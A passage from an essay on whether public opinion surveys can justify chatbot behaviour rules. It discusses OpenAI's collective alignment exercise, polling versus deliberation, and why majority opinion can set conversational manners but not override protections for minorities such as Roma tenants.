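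OpenAI ran a similar exercise for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, it reported that it had held pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec and found that the two largely agreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80%, with participants originally from more than 50 countries, and says that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content. The survey averaged about 20 people per country, too few to show what people in any one country wanted.

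OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The company therefore kept the final say, as Anthropic had. That power is defensible when it is used to block a popular proposal that would harm a minority, but a company could also use it to reject a proposal just because it would cost money. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the company publishes each rejected proposal with its reasons. OpenAI did release the participants' answers, so others can at least check its summary of what the participants wanted.

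Both exercises were closer to polling than to full deliberation, in which people hear evidence, question experts and argue with one another before deciding. Deliberation lets participants dispute a rule and change their minds, which Talat and colleagues consider essential to ethics. It is also the nearest practical substitute for Yudkowsky's better-informed public. But it is slow and involves few people, and the organizers influence the outcome when they choose the evidence. Continuous tracking could show when to deliberate again. If support for a rule fell from 80% to 55%, the developer would have good reason to reopen the discussion, but not yet to drop the rule.

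### Reports, manners and protections

What opinion tracking can justify depends on how a developer wants to use it. Accurate tracking is enough for reporting opinion. A chatbot can say what share of Americans find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, and moral realists and relativists can both accept the figure as true. The chatbot should name the population and the date, and give separate figures for groups that differ widely. If it shortened the report to "it's okay", it would repeat Delphi's mistake.

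Tracking opinion can also help a developer choose a chatbot's default formality, which subjects it treats carefully, and whether it gives opinions without being asked. Opinion is a suitable guide here because attitudes partly determine what is polite, the people affected are mostly the users, and anyone who dislikes the default can ask for something else. If a survey shows that most people in a country find it rude to be addressed by their first name, that is a good reason to use surnames there.

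Popular support doesn't make a claim true or settle a dispute. If a country is split 55 to 45 on a policy, the split justifies a chatbot telling users that people disagree, but not siding with the majority. If 60% of people believed something false about a vaccine, the developer would have a reason to make the chatbot explain the evidence more carefully, not to make it repeat the error. A chatbot that treated gay couples less warmly when public acceptance fell would be treating some users worse than others, which is more than a matter of manners.

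Tracking public opinion gives developers the weakest justification when they set prohibitions that protect minorities. For example, a developer might forbid a chatbot to help landlords turn away Roma tenants. If that rule lapsed wherever most people opposed it, Roma would lose its protection where they most need it. Most of the philosophical positions support keeping the rule, though a relativist who considers only reported attitudes would not. Anyone who thinks the people affected should decide has to include the tenants. A realist can say that the majority is mistaken, and a constructivist can say that its prejudice conflicts with its own belief in equal treatment. Few people would accept a procedure that allowed such discrimination if they didn't know whether they would be Roma.

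Opinion data can still show where hostility is rising, where the rule needs a better explanation, and which prejudices a model may have picked up from its training text. Surveys of Roma people should count for more, because they know better than their neighbors which kinds of treatment harm them.

The serious objection is that if a majority can't change such rules, a company controls them. Democracies have a similar problem with judges, and deal with it partly by requiring published reasons and allowing appeals. A developer could do the same, and could also refuse to add a restriction aimed at a minority unless most of that minority agreed to it. In 1968, only 20% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, but 56% of non-white Americans did, so this requirement would have blocked a rule against it.
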